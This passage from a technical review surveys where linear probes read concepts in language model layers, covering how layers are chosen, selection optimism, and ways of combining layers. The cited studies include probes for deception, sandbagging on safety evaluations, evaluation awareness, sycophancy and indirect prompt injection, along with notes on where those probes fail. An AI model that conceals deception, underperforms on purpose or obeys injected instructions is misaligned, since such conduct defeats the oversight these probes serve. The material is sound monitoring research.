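Probe accuracy often rises with depth and then plateaus. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), probes for four sentence patterns were at or near chance (25%) in layer 1 of BERT, an older 12-layer language model, and above 90% in every later layer. The rise marks the depth at which the pattern becomes linearly readable. The plateau is less informative because later layers inherit the residual stream, so the ten layers after layer 2 may be near-copies of it. The curve also doesn't show whether two layers misclassify the same examples, which largely determines how much a probe gains by combining them.

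In some sweeps, scores are high almost from the first layer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions for harmful requests in 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In three of the four model families, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from early layers onward. When scores are this high across layers, the choice of layer hardly matters, and the best layer's position means little. In the Qwen3.5 family, the layer selected on validation data was 10 in the base model and 22 in the instruction-tuned one.

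Scores would also be high this early if the probes relied largely on vocabulary. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, and nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones typically didn't. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation because it alone separated the two sources almost perfectly. Other differences in wording may remain, though the test set included 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

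In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, the ordinary linear score's AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 and recovered to 0.975 at layer 22 in the instruction-tuned model. A score based on the angle between the activation and a fitted direction had an AUROC above 0.95 throughout. The angle depends on w·h/‖h‖, so it is unaffected by the activation's length. Variation in length may have obscured the signal in the linear score, although the fitted directions also differed. Anyone who tried only the linear score would have judged layers 2 to 20 poor, even though the concept was easy to read there.

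A narrow peak is more suspect than a plateau. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a concept should rarely be readable at layer 20 but not at layers 19 and 21. This can happen if one layer writes the concept and the next cancels it, but a small test set can also produce such a peak by chance.

### Middle peaks and late decline

In many language models, performance peaks near the middle layers and declines towards the last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activations of every layer on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer inflates this gap somewhat,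 but is unlikely to account for a 16% difference.

They suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, while middle layers discard detail and keep what is generally useful. In Pythia, the activations of a text's tokens spread over fewer directions in the middle layers than before or after, which they interpret as compression. BERT, which sees the whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right, showed little of this. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which linear probes had the most difficulty identifying the input token from its activation in roughly the middle half of the network. Layers therefore do not progress steadily from words to meaning, and a late decline in probe performance may reflect a return to information about particular tokens.

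Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. Accuracy rose up to the last layer in four of them and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece from left to right. They conclude that this kind of training causes the middle peak. But Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, later found that intermediate layers sometimes did best in other image models too, especially on images unlike the training data. When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse, so the best layer on familiar data may not be the best under distribution shift.

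Odonnat and colleagues also swept language models, training over 54,000 probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over tokens, and the 24 classification tasks covered 31 languages. They read eight points inside each layer, such as the output of attention and the input of the MLP, rather than only the residual stream after it. The best point was at a relative depth of about 0.7 in Qwen3 and 0.5 in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. It beat the residual stream after the last layer by 2 to 4 percentage points, with the largest gain in Qwen3 8B, from 57.6% to 61.6%.

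Most of this gain came from choosing where to read within a layer. Choosing the best layer but still reading the residual stream achieved only 39% of the gain on average. A fixed rule of reading at 60% depth, after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP, achieved 86%. This rule improved accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Reading the residual stream at the same depth improved it by 0.5 points on average, and did worse than reading the last layer in Llama 3 1B. The researchers chose the rule after seeing results on the same benchmark, so the 86% figure is probably somewhat too high.

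The advantage of the normalised vector is surprising, because it contains nearly the same information as the stream. Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. This may help by preventing tokens with very long activation vectors from dominating the average over tokens. Rescaling also changes how strongly regularisation affects each coordinate. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent difference between layers is a difference in scale, and the same may be true of the Qwen2.5 valley.

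### Where truthfulness peaks

Truthfulness probes follow the same broad pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction. They scored each layer by how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. Scores peaked at intermediate layers, at layer 33 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They also compared four chat models with their base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The best layer was the same in each pair, although they tested only every fifth layer for the 70B pair and could have missed a small difference. Performance fell more sharply in the late layers of the base models.

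The late decline was in transfer, so it could mean either that truthfulness is harder to read in late layers or that the model represents different kinds of truth less similarly there. Most models had two peaks, one in the middle layers and one in the late layers, in transfer between these statements and sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Reporting only the best layer would hide one of these peaks.

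In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word matched the answer's correctness. As in Leung's second experiment, neither the answer nor the added word reveals the label alone, so the probe can't rely on an answer's length or style. Small neural-network probes did best at layers 14, 14 and 20, at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.56. The sweep began at layer 10, so it doesn't show what earlier layers contain.

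The best layer also depended on the kind of probe. In the 28-layer Llama model, it was layer 14 for the neural network probe, 16 for a linear probe adjusted for covariance, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for the mean difference. The last two had validation AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.55, so their peaks are not very reliable. Labels and token position mattered as well. For Qwen, a neural network probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers at the answer's last token peaked at layer 10, the edge of the sweep, instead of layer 20.

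Probes for other concepts and in other models work best at different depths. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the best depth for hallucination probes in seven models. It ranged from 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small to 85% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B, except in one model where the probe worked best at the embeddings. The researchers could not tell whether that exception was real or caused by a fault in their data extraction. The middle layer is a reasonable first guess for a language model, but the best layer can be far from it.

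### Evaluation awareness and model size

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models for it and reported that the signal grew with model size according to a power law and usually peaked in the early to middle layers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did the same with more sizes per family. Manek computed mean-difference directions from 203 pairs of prompts and tested them on 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. The last column below shows how often each model was right when Manek asked it which kind of prompt it was reading.

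| Model | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC at that layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |
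| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 52% |

The signal did not grow steadily with model size in any family. Its location changed more strikingly. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer moved from the end of the network in smaller models to much earlier in the largest ones. The smallest Qwen model is an exception, and the two Llama models are too close in size to show a trend. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, which would make it accessible in earlier layers.

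The layer-0 baseline suggests that the prompts' wording could explain the most extreme case. A depth of 0.02 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B is the first layer. Manek read each layer's input, which for the first layer is the raw embedding, so the score depends only on which words appear and how often. Manek also computed the directions at the position of an answer letter, such as A or B, whose embedding doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. If the layer numbering is as described, the direction there can reflect only the difference between the letters. An AUROC of 0.75 would then be evidence of a difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt, not evidence that the model recognises a test.

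The scoring is also generous. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, and Manek also counts a deviation in either direction as separation. Llorente-Saguer scored random directions this way on harmful and harmless prompts, and they averaged about 0.64 across the 12 models and reached 0.74 in one. Those prompts differ from Manek's, but the comparison makes peaks between 0.59 and 0.87, each the highest of many layers, much less impressive. The shift with size is interesting but needs testing on other data.

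### When the choice of layer hardly matters

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, compared the layer with other choices in building a probe. Their probes learn from a model that processes the same factual statement under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one telling it to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of system prompts, statements, tokens and layers, and tested them on examples from three deception datasets. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%.

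For this kind of probe, time spent improving the training prompts is likely to help more than time spent looking for the perfect layer. In the same study, probes trained directly on examples from each of ten deception datasets reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. The probe trained on generic honest-or-deceptive prompts scored only 0.374 on one of the ten, worse than guessing. The model's activations evidently allowed good detection, but the generic prompts had led the probe to the wrong direction.

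Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all roughly between the middle and three quarters of the way through the model, so the 2.7% does not show that layers are interchangeable. The share of variance that layer explains depends on which layers are tested. Suppose that a probe's average AUROC is 0.80 at each of three layers, and that it varies across system prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, with each prompt shifting it by the same amount at every layer. Layer then explains none of the variance. If a fourth layer is added where every probe scores 0.50, layer explains 69% of the variance and the system prompt 23%, although the scores at the original three layers have not changed.

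The deception study and the sweeps are therefore compatible. A probe performs about the same anywhere on a plateau but can lose all its signal when moved off it. In the Qwen2.5 models Llorente-Saguer tested, moving a mean-difference probe from layer 22 into the valley lowered its AUROC by more than 0.15, while a similar move made little difference in the other three families.

### Readable is not the same as used

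A sweep shows where a probe can read a concept, but it doesn't show whether or where the model uses it. There is a hint of this in Manek's table. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models had the highest AUROCs in their family but did no better than guessing when asked directly. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC of all and was also at chance, though it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. These mismatches are not proof, because a model may use information that it can't report on request, and some of the probe scores may reflect wording alone.

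In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by intervening on Gemma 2 2B. They split the model's computations into small components, called features, and traced which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's top-ranked token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed the top-ranked token every time but lowered the average score only to 101.8.

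This separation is partly a result of the method, since the first group by definition excludes the features found to influence the token. It was also less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases. And a concept that doesn't change the next token could still affect the rest of a reply. Still, the toxicity result shows that much of what a probe detects at a layer can be removed without changing the next token.

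## How to choose one layer, and how the choice misleads

A sweep gives one score per layer. Choosing the layer with the highest score and reporting that score as the probe's performance can mislead in two ways. The highest score is partly due to chance, so on average it overstates the probe's performance (selection optimism). The chosen layer may also do poorly on the text that the probe has to classify later.

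### A procedure for choosing

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set. Keep related examples on the same side, such as the two halves of a contrasting pair or all texts from one source.
2. Score every layer by cross-validation within the training set. In five-fold cross-validation, this means dividing the training set into five parts, again keeping related examples together, then training a probe on four parts and scoring it on the fifth. Each part takes one turn as the fifth, and the layer's score is the average of the five results.
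3. Settle near-ties between layers by a rule written down before the sweep.
4. Fix the layer and train the final probe on the whole training set.
5. Score that probe on the test set, once.

If related examples appear in both the training and test sets, the sweep can point to the wrong layer. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read spelling properties of a word, such as its last letter or most frequent letter. In an early run with about 100 words, they split the examples at random, so the same word could appear in both sets. A probe on Qwen3 8B then identified the most frequent letter with 100% accuracy, peaking at layer 2, because it could memorise the words. When they kept each word in a single set, accuracy was 36%, hardly better than the 31% from always giving the most common answer. That result was also misleading, because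 each fold had only about 26 training words. With 6,000 words and the same grouping, accuracy was 85%, against a baseline of 26%. The runs also differed in other respects, such as the number of examples, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of the split.

With contrasting pairs, the leak has the opposite effect. Suppose a pair's activations are c + d in the positive class and c − d in the negative class, where c is what the two texts have in common. If only c − d is in the training set, it adds −(c − d)/n to the mean-difference direction, where n is the number of negative training examples. This changes the score of c + d by −(‖c‖² − ‖d‖²)/n. When c is longer than d, the training example lowers its partner's score, moving it towards the wrong class, so splitting pairs between the training and test sets can make a good layer look bad.

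Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers of Llama 3.1 8B for three behaviours: deception, sycophancy and awareness that a conversation has high stakes. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, with each pair kept in the same fold. They scored the layers with the mean difference, which takes little compute even for 160 fits (32 layers times five folds). Using the same layer for logistic regression and other probes slightly favours the mean difference, as they acknowledge, because different kinds of probe can peak at different layers.

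The rule gave layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. But for deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1. The rule chose layer 12 over 13 only because it takes the earliest. The other eight layers scored at most 0.004 lower, which is weak evidence that they are worse. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that when scores are this close to the ceiling, ties decide the winner, and the winner changes with the random seed.

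A researcher could instead treat all layers scoring within one standard error of the best as tied and take the middle one. Sadeghi and Becker use a band of this width when they compare probe directions. The middle layer's neighbours also score well, so its score is less likely to be a fluke. Harder selection data would help more, because it would spread the scores out again.

### How much too high the best score is

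Suppose probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher measures each on 200 test examples. The measured accuracies vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent across layers, the highest of the 32 measurements is on average about 2.07 standard errors, or 5.8 points, above the true accuracy, so a researcher who chose that layer would report about 86%.

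The layers of a real model share many of their errors, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and the researcher scores them all on the same examples. Suppose the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. Each layer's error then consists of a common part, with a share ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − ρ. The common part raises or lowers all layers together, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the layers' own parts inflate the maximum:

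selection optimism ≈ m × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard error and m is the expected maximum of independent standard normal values, one per layer (2.07 for 32 layers). With ρ = 0.9, the optimism falls from 5.8 points to about 1.8, as it would with ten times as many test examples. The number of layers matters much less. Without any correlation, the optimism would be about 3.3 points for five layers and 6.8 for 80.

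In this example, all layers are equally good, so the choice of layer does no harm, but the reported score is too high. If one layer were far better than the others, it would score highest nearly every time, and its score would hardly be inflated. For a given test set, selection optimism is therefore largest when the layers are equally good.

Choosing the highest-scoring layer can also make it look as if a layer has signal when none does. If all 32 layers are at chance on 200 balanced examples, each layer's accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best layer will score about 57% on average if the errors are independent. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the labels and repeating the sweep many times, including the choice of the best layer. The best score with the real labels then has to exceed the best scores from the shuffled runs rather than just 50%.

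Acharya and colleagues measured selection optimism directly. They tested 16 models on eleven spelling tasks with about 800 examples each, reading 12 evenly spaced layers per model and dividing the examples into three folds. For each test fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two. They compared the resulting accuracy with that of the layer with the highest average over all three folds. The layer chosen on all three folds scored higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The formula predicts a gap of about 0.023 for 12 independent layers with a true accuracy of 80%. The measured gaps are smaller, as one would expect if the layers share errors or differ in quality.

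These values may be slightly too low. With folds A, B and C, when A was the test fold, Acharya and colleagues chose the layer by its accuracy on B and C. But the probe they scored on B had trained on A and C, so the labels in A had some influence on the layer used to test A. A fully nested procedure would avoid this by choosing the layer with a separate cross-validation within B and C. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this but did not run one. The 0.019 is also an average over models, so the figure for a single model could be higher.

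Reading 12 layers in every model also made the comparison between models fairer. Preliminary runs had used every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. Taking the best of 24 layers in a small model and the best of 80 in a large one slightly favours the large model, even if both represent the concept equally well.

Researchers rarely select only the layer. For most of their single-layer probes, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared 40 combinations of five depths and eight regularisation strengths on every random sample of training data. Each combination is another chance for a lucky score, so researchers have to make all such choices before the final test. Wu and Wei scored each sample's probe once, on 36,000 test examples that they had not used for training. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on a test set of that size would be about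 0.2 percentage points.

### When the text changes

Cross-validation doesn't show which layer will work on a different kind of text, because all the folds come from the same data. Bajwa and Poesio's results show how much performance can change. For each behaviour, the table gives the AUROC of the best of their five probes at the chosen layer.

| Behaviour | Chosen layer (of 32) | Held-out data of the same kind | Other data |
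|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 (scripted scenarios), 0.706 (role-play) |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The scripted scenarios resemble the training data. In both, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same reply, and only the system prompt makes one deceptive. In the role-play data, the replies differ. Bajwa and Poesio fitted all their detectors at the chosen layer, so it isn't clear whether another layer would have done better on the role-play data or whether the training pairs would have led to the wrong direction at every layer.

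Earlier work on a larger model had better results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two simple datasets, contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and short role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes could detect the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. They still did not consider this good enough to be a robust defence against deception.

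According to Bajwa and Poesio, this probe read layer 22 of 80 and reached 0.964 on the role-play data, where theirs reached 0.706. They suggest that model size explains the gap, which is plausible, but the relative depth also differed (0.28 for this probe, 0.38 for theirs). Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 for the same 70B model. So two groups can choose layers eleven apart in one model and both get useful probes, if the probes are for different data.

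*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed depth profiles under distribution shift. Indirect prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an e-mail or a web page. The probes use the activation just before the model begins its reply to predict whether the latest material contained an attack. Dong and colleagues combined agent instructions, types of task and types of attack into 92 settings. They trained the probes on 8 of these and tested them on 16 in which the instructions, tasks and attacks were all new.

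| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC on new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 of 32 | 0.06 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 20 of 24 | 0.83 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 of 64 | 0.28 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.88 | 0.951 |
| GLM-5.2 (753B) | 38 of 78 | 0.49 | 0.948 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 92 of 93 | 0.99 | 0.960 |

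The best depth ranges from 6% to 99%, with no clear relation to model size. But Dong and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and picked the best one using the test results. Each AUROC is therefore an upper bound on what any rule for choosing among the same probes could score on the same test data. They say that the figures describe the strongest readable signal, not the performance of a method for choosing layers.

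How far a real choice of layer would fall below the bound depends on the model. A comparison of several token positions also included averages over all layers. At the position where Qwen3 8B's best layer was again 34, the average layer reached 0.948 on the new settings and the best reached 0.976, so even a random choice would have scored only about 0.03 below the best on average. In Qwen3.5 9B, the average layer reached 0.718 and the best 0.926. Its average on the training data was 0.982, which left little room to tell good layers from bad ones. Layer 6 was best on the training data, but layer 2 was best on the new settings.

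The exact position of a peak is also less informative than it appears in the table. When Dong and colleagues read the next token in Qwen3.5 9B, the best layer moved from 2 to 14, but AUROC barely changed (0.926 to 0.925). The best layer also depended on the type of attack. In Gemma 4 31B, it was layer 53 on the main test set and layer 7 on attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded, where AUROC was 0.992 without retraining. When they read three adjacent layers at once, average AUROC fell slightly and still depended on which three they chose.

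For practical use, they recommend choosing the layer on a small calibration set of labelled attacks and fixing it before testing on new data. The calibration set should differ from the training data in the same way the later text will. Their own data would allow this, because 68 settings are in neither the training set nor the strictest test set, and each is new in one or two respects.

A small calibration set can be enough to choose a layer when the layers' accuracies differ a lot on new text. Suppose one layer is 95% accurate on familiar text and 70% on new text, while another is 92% and 85% accurate. The first would score higher in cross-validation on familiar text. With 200 calibration examples of new text, the 15-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 4 points, so the second would almost certainly score higher. Choosing the layer by its calibration score still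 inflates that score, so the researcher needs other data for the final test.

If the training data contains several kinds of text, a researcher can choose the layer where probes transfer best between them, without collecting more data, as Ying and colleagues did. To save time, they ranked the layers using only logistic regression on averaged tokens, then compared other probes and token choices at the five best layers. This would have excluded any layer that does well only at the last token. The chosen layer's transfer score also tends to be too high, because the layer was chosen for that score. To get a fair estimate, a researcher could leave out one kind of text, choose the layer using the rest, and test on the kind left out.

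### Fixed depths

Some researchers skip the sweep and read a fixed relative depth. This avoids selection optimism, but the fixed layer may be a poor one. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to read each of their three models at a relative depth of about 0.44, then checked that choice against a sweep of ten depths. They used three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment, and whether the model could produce a correct answer to a trivia question. The fixed layer's AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept.

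Other depths would have worked almost as well. In the same sweep, the largest gap to the best layer was 0.012 at a depth of 0.625, and a little over 0.02 at 0.75 and 0.875. Only the early layers were clearly worse, with AUROC between 0.65 and 0.92 at a depth of 0.125, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 at the fixed layer. The result supports reading from almost any layer from 3/8 of the depth onwards, more than it supports 0.44 in particular.

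Wu and Wei found a later optimum when they tested every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 labelled examples, using pairs of factual statements that differed only in the answer. The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through each model, from layer 16 of 24 in the smallest to layer 64 of 80 in the largest. AUROC was 0.018 to 0.085 higher there than at the last layer. The two statements in a pair share almost all their words, so vocabulary gives the probe little information, which may be why deeper layers work better. For this task, a default of 60% to 80% depth looks safer than 44%. Odonnat and colleagues' 60% rule is at the lower end of that range.

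Other papers fix more than one depth. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception probes at 20% depth, which an earlier benchmark had used, and at 66%. The 66% figure comes from earlier work in which detection peaked in the middle-to-late layers and declined sharply in the last third of the network. That depth is right at the edge of the decline, so if the decline starts slightly earlier in another model, the probe could fall inside it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six depths from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes it less likely that all of them miss the concept.

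Relative depth may not be the right way to transfer a choice of layer from one model to another. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, found that the distance from the last layer was more stable. In the 28-layer Qwen3 0.6B, the median best layer was 19, which is 68% of the way through and nine layers from the end. In the 64-layer Qwen3 32B, the median best layer was 53 or 57, depending on the token position. Both are closer to layer 55, which is nine layers from the end, than to about layer 43, which is 68% of the way through. But the comparison covered only three models, all from one family, and the distance from the end varied with the dataset, from 15 layers for trivia questions to as few as three for medical ones.

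A default depth can fail to transfer even between models in the same family. In *Detection Without Correction*, the best depth for hallucination probes was 47% in Pythia 1.4B but 25% in Pythia 6.9B.

A default layer is adequate if it falls well inside a broad band of layers where the concept is readable. Training probes at three or four widely spaced depths is usually enough to check this. If their scores on the relevant kind of text agree to within the standard error, a full sweep would add little. With 200 examples and a standard error of 2.8 points, a sweep could not reliably find a layer that is one point better. A default also makes sense when a study compares something other than layers, as Sadeghi and Becker compare directions, because it keeps the layer the same for every method. For a new concept, an untested model family or text unlike the training data, the best depths in Dong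 and colleagues' eight models are a good reason to run the sweep and choose the layer on a separate calibration set.

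## Experiments that compare one layer with many

Probing several layers removes the need to pick one, and it may combine evidence that no single layer holds. But it also requires estimating more weights and risks including layers without signal. How serious that risk is depends partly on how the probe combines its layers, because only some designs can drop a layer from the score.

### Ways to combine layers

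Concatenation gives every layer its own block of weights and fits all the blocks together:

score = Σ_l w_l·h_l + b

The sum runs over the layers that the probe reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this form at every token of a conversation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A layer without signal drops out of the sum only if training brings its block of weights close to zero, which depends on the penalty and the amount of data. If the weights stay larger, the harm also depends on how much the layer's activations vary. At the last token of a chat prompt, the embedding layer is usually identical for every prompt, so it adds neither signal nor noise.

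Score averaging trains a separate probe on each of L layers and takes the mean of their scores:

score = (1/L) Σ_l (w_l·h_l + b_l)

Averaging the scores of single-layer probes also gives a weighted sum of the joined activations, so a probe trained on the concatenated layers could in principle learn the same weights. Each single-layer probe is fitted only to its own layer, so adding layers doesn't make it harder to fit. But separate fitting also means that one layer's weights can't be adjusted to suit another's, for instance to subtract noise that the two layers share. And a layer without signal still gets a fixed 1/L share of the average.

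Some designs learn how much weight each layer gets. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first reduce the tokens at each layer to one vector v_l, and then weight the layers with what they call a scoring attention gate:

s_l = tanh(g·v_l)

α_l = exp(s_l) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

score = w·(Σ_l α_l v_l) + b

The second line is a softmax, which turns the s_l into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe learns g and w and recomputes the layer weights for every text. Because tanh keeps each s_l between −1 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest. The gate can therefore reduce the weight of a layer without signal, but never to zero. All layers also share the same w, so the design works well only if the concept has a similar direction in the layers that carry signal. Concatenation doesn't need this, because it fits a separate direction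 for each layer.

Attention across layers uses the same mechanism that transformers use between tokens. Learned matrices turn each v_l into a query q_l, a key k_l and a value u_l, and each layer's vector becomes a mixture of all the layers' values:

v′_l = Σ_m α_lm u_m, where α_lm is proportional to exp(q_l·k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys. These weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the probe can almost exclude a layer for some texts and not for others. But it has to learn this from labelled examples, and it has many more parameters to train. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gate has about 100,000 trainable parameters and the attention version about 35 million, counting the parts that combine tokens.

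*Telling FIBS* describes a related design, the axial probe, which alternates between attention across tokens and attention across six layers. It adds a learned vector to each activation to mark which layer it came from. The probe can use this vector to ignore a layer without having to identify the layer from its activations.

A researcher can also add layers one at a time. Let S be the set of layers chosen so far and V(S) the validation score of a probe that reads them. Starting from an empty set, each step adds the layer

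l* = the l outside S with the highest V(S ∪ {l})

and the procedure stops when the best addition improves V by less than a margin fixed in advance. A layer without signal should stay out, because adding it doesn't help on validation data. The margin is necessary because of selection optimism. In the earlier example with 200 examples and errors correlated at 0.9, the best of about 30 useless additions would appear to improve accuracy by 1.8 points. The procedure is also slow. Running it to the end on 32 layers takes 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 fits, or 2,640 with five-fold cross-validation.

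Greedy addition has an advantage over any rule that judges layers separately, because it tests each layer together with those already chosen. The early layer described above was at chance by itself but raised accuracy from 69% to 97.7% when a probe subtracted its noise from a later layer. Greedy addition would start with the later layer and find the early one at the second step, if its probes adjust for covariance. It can still miss two layers that are useful together if neither alone does noticeably better than chance.

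### What averaging does with 24 layers without signal

A small example shows how much giving each layer a fixed weight of 1/L can lower AUROC. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of 32 layers and rescales each probe's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The average scores of the two classes differ by δ in 8 informative layers and are equal in the other 24. A score's separation is the difference between its class averages divided by its standard deviation within a class. For Gaussian scores, AUROC is then Φ(separation/√2).

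If all errors are independent, averaging the 8 informative layers leaves the difference at δ and reduces the standard deviation to 1/√8, so the separation rises to √8 × δ, or 2.83δ. Averaging all 32 layers reduces the difference to 8δ/32 = δ/4, while the standard deviation falls only to 1/√32. The 24 extra layers therefore halve the separation to 1.41δ, which is still larger than the separation from any single layer.

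That last advantage depends on the layers making independent errors. If the 8 informative layers all make the same errors, averaging them leaves the separation at δ. In the sum of all 32 scores, the informative layers then contribute a variance of 8² = 64 and the others 24, so the separation is 8δ/√88 ≈ 0.85δ, which is worse than using one informative layer.

| Layers in the average | Errors | Separation | AUROC if δ = 2 |
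|---|---|---|---|
| 1 informative | – | δ | 0.92 |
| 8 informative | all independent | 2.83δ | nearly 1 |
| 8 informative, 24 without signal | all independent | 1.41δ | 0.98 |
| 8 informative | shared by the 8 | δ | 0.92 |
| 8 informative, 24 without signal | shared by the 8, independent in the 24 | 0.85δ | 0.89 |
| 8 informative, 24 without signal | shared by the 8, and separately by the 24 | 0.32δ | 0.67 |

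The last row may be closer to a real network than the row above it, because neighbouring layers without signal also resemble one another. Their noise then no longer averages out, and the 24 layers without signal outweigh the 8 with it.

Between the two extremes, suppose any two informative layers have errors with correlation ρ, and the other 24 are independent. The separation is

8δ / √(8 + 56ρ + 24)

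This equals δ when ρ = 4/7, or about 0.57. Averaging all 32 layers is better than using one informative layer when ρ is below that value, and worse when ρ is above it.

The example assumes that every layer's score varies equally, which causes much of the loss in separation. A well-regularised probe on a layer without signal gives nearly the same score to every text, so it hardly affects an average of raw scores. If the scores from the 24 layers without signal had independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the separation would be 0.99δ in the shared case and 2.67δ in the independent one. Rescaling all scores to the same variance restores the noise from these layers. An overfitted probe on such a layer also adds noise, because it gives new texts confident but unfounded scores.

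A combination rule can also work well without identifying the useless layers with certainty, as long as it clearly favours the informative ones. If each informative layer had 7.4 times the weight of each useless one, the largest ratio that Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate allows, the separation would be 2.75δ with independent errors and almost exactly δ with shared ones.

### A rule that drops layers by their training loss

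*Telling FIBS* uses training loss to keep useless layers out of an average. The researchers trained separate probes at six depths to detect statements that a model believes to be false, then averaged the probabilities from only the layers where the training loss (the logarithmic error described earlier) was below 0.6. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so a probe with a loss above 0.6 has learned hardly anything.

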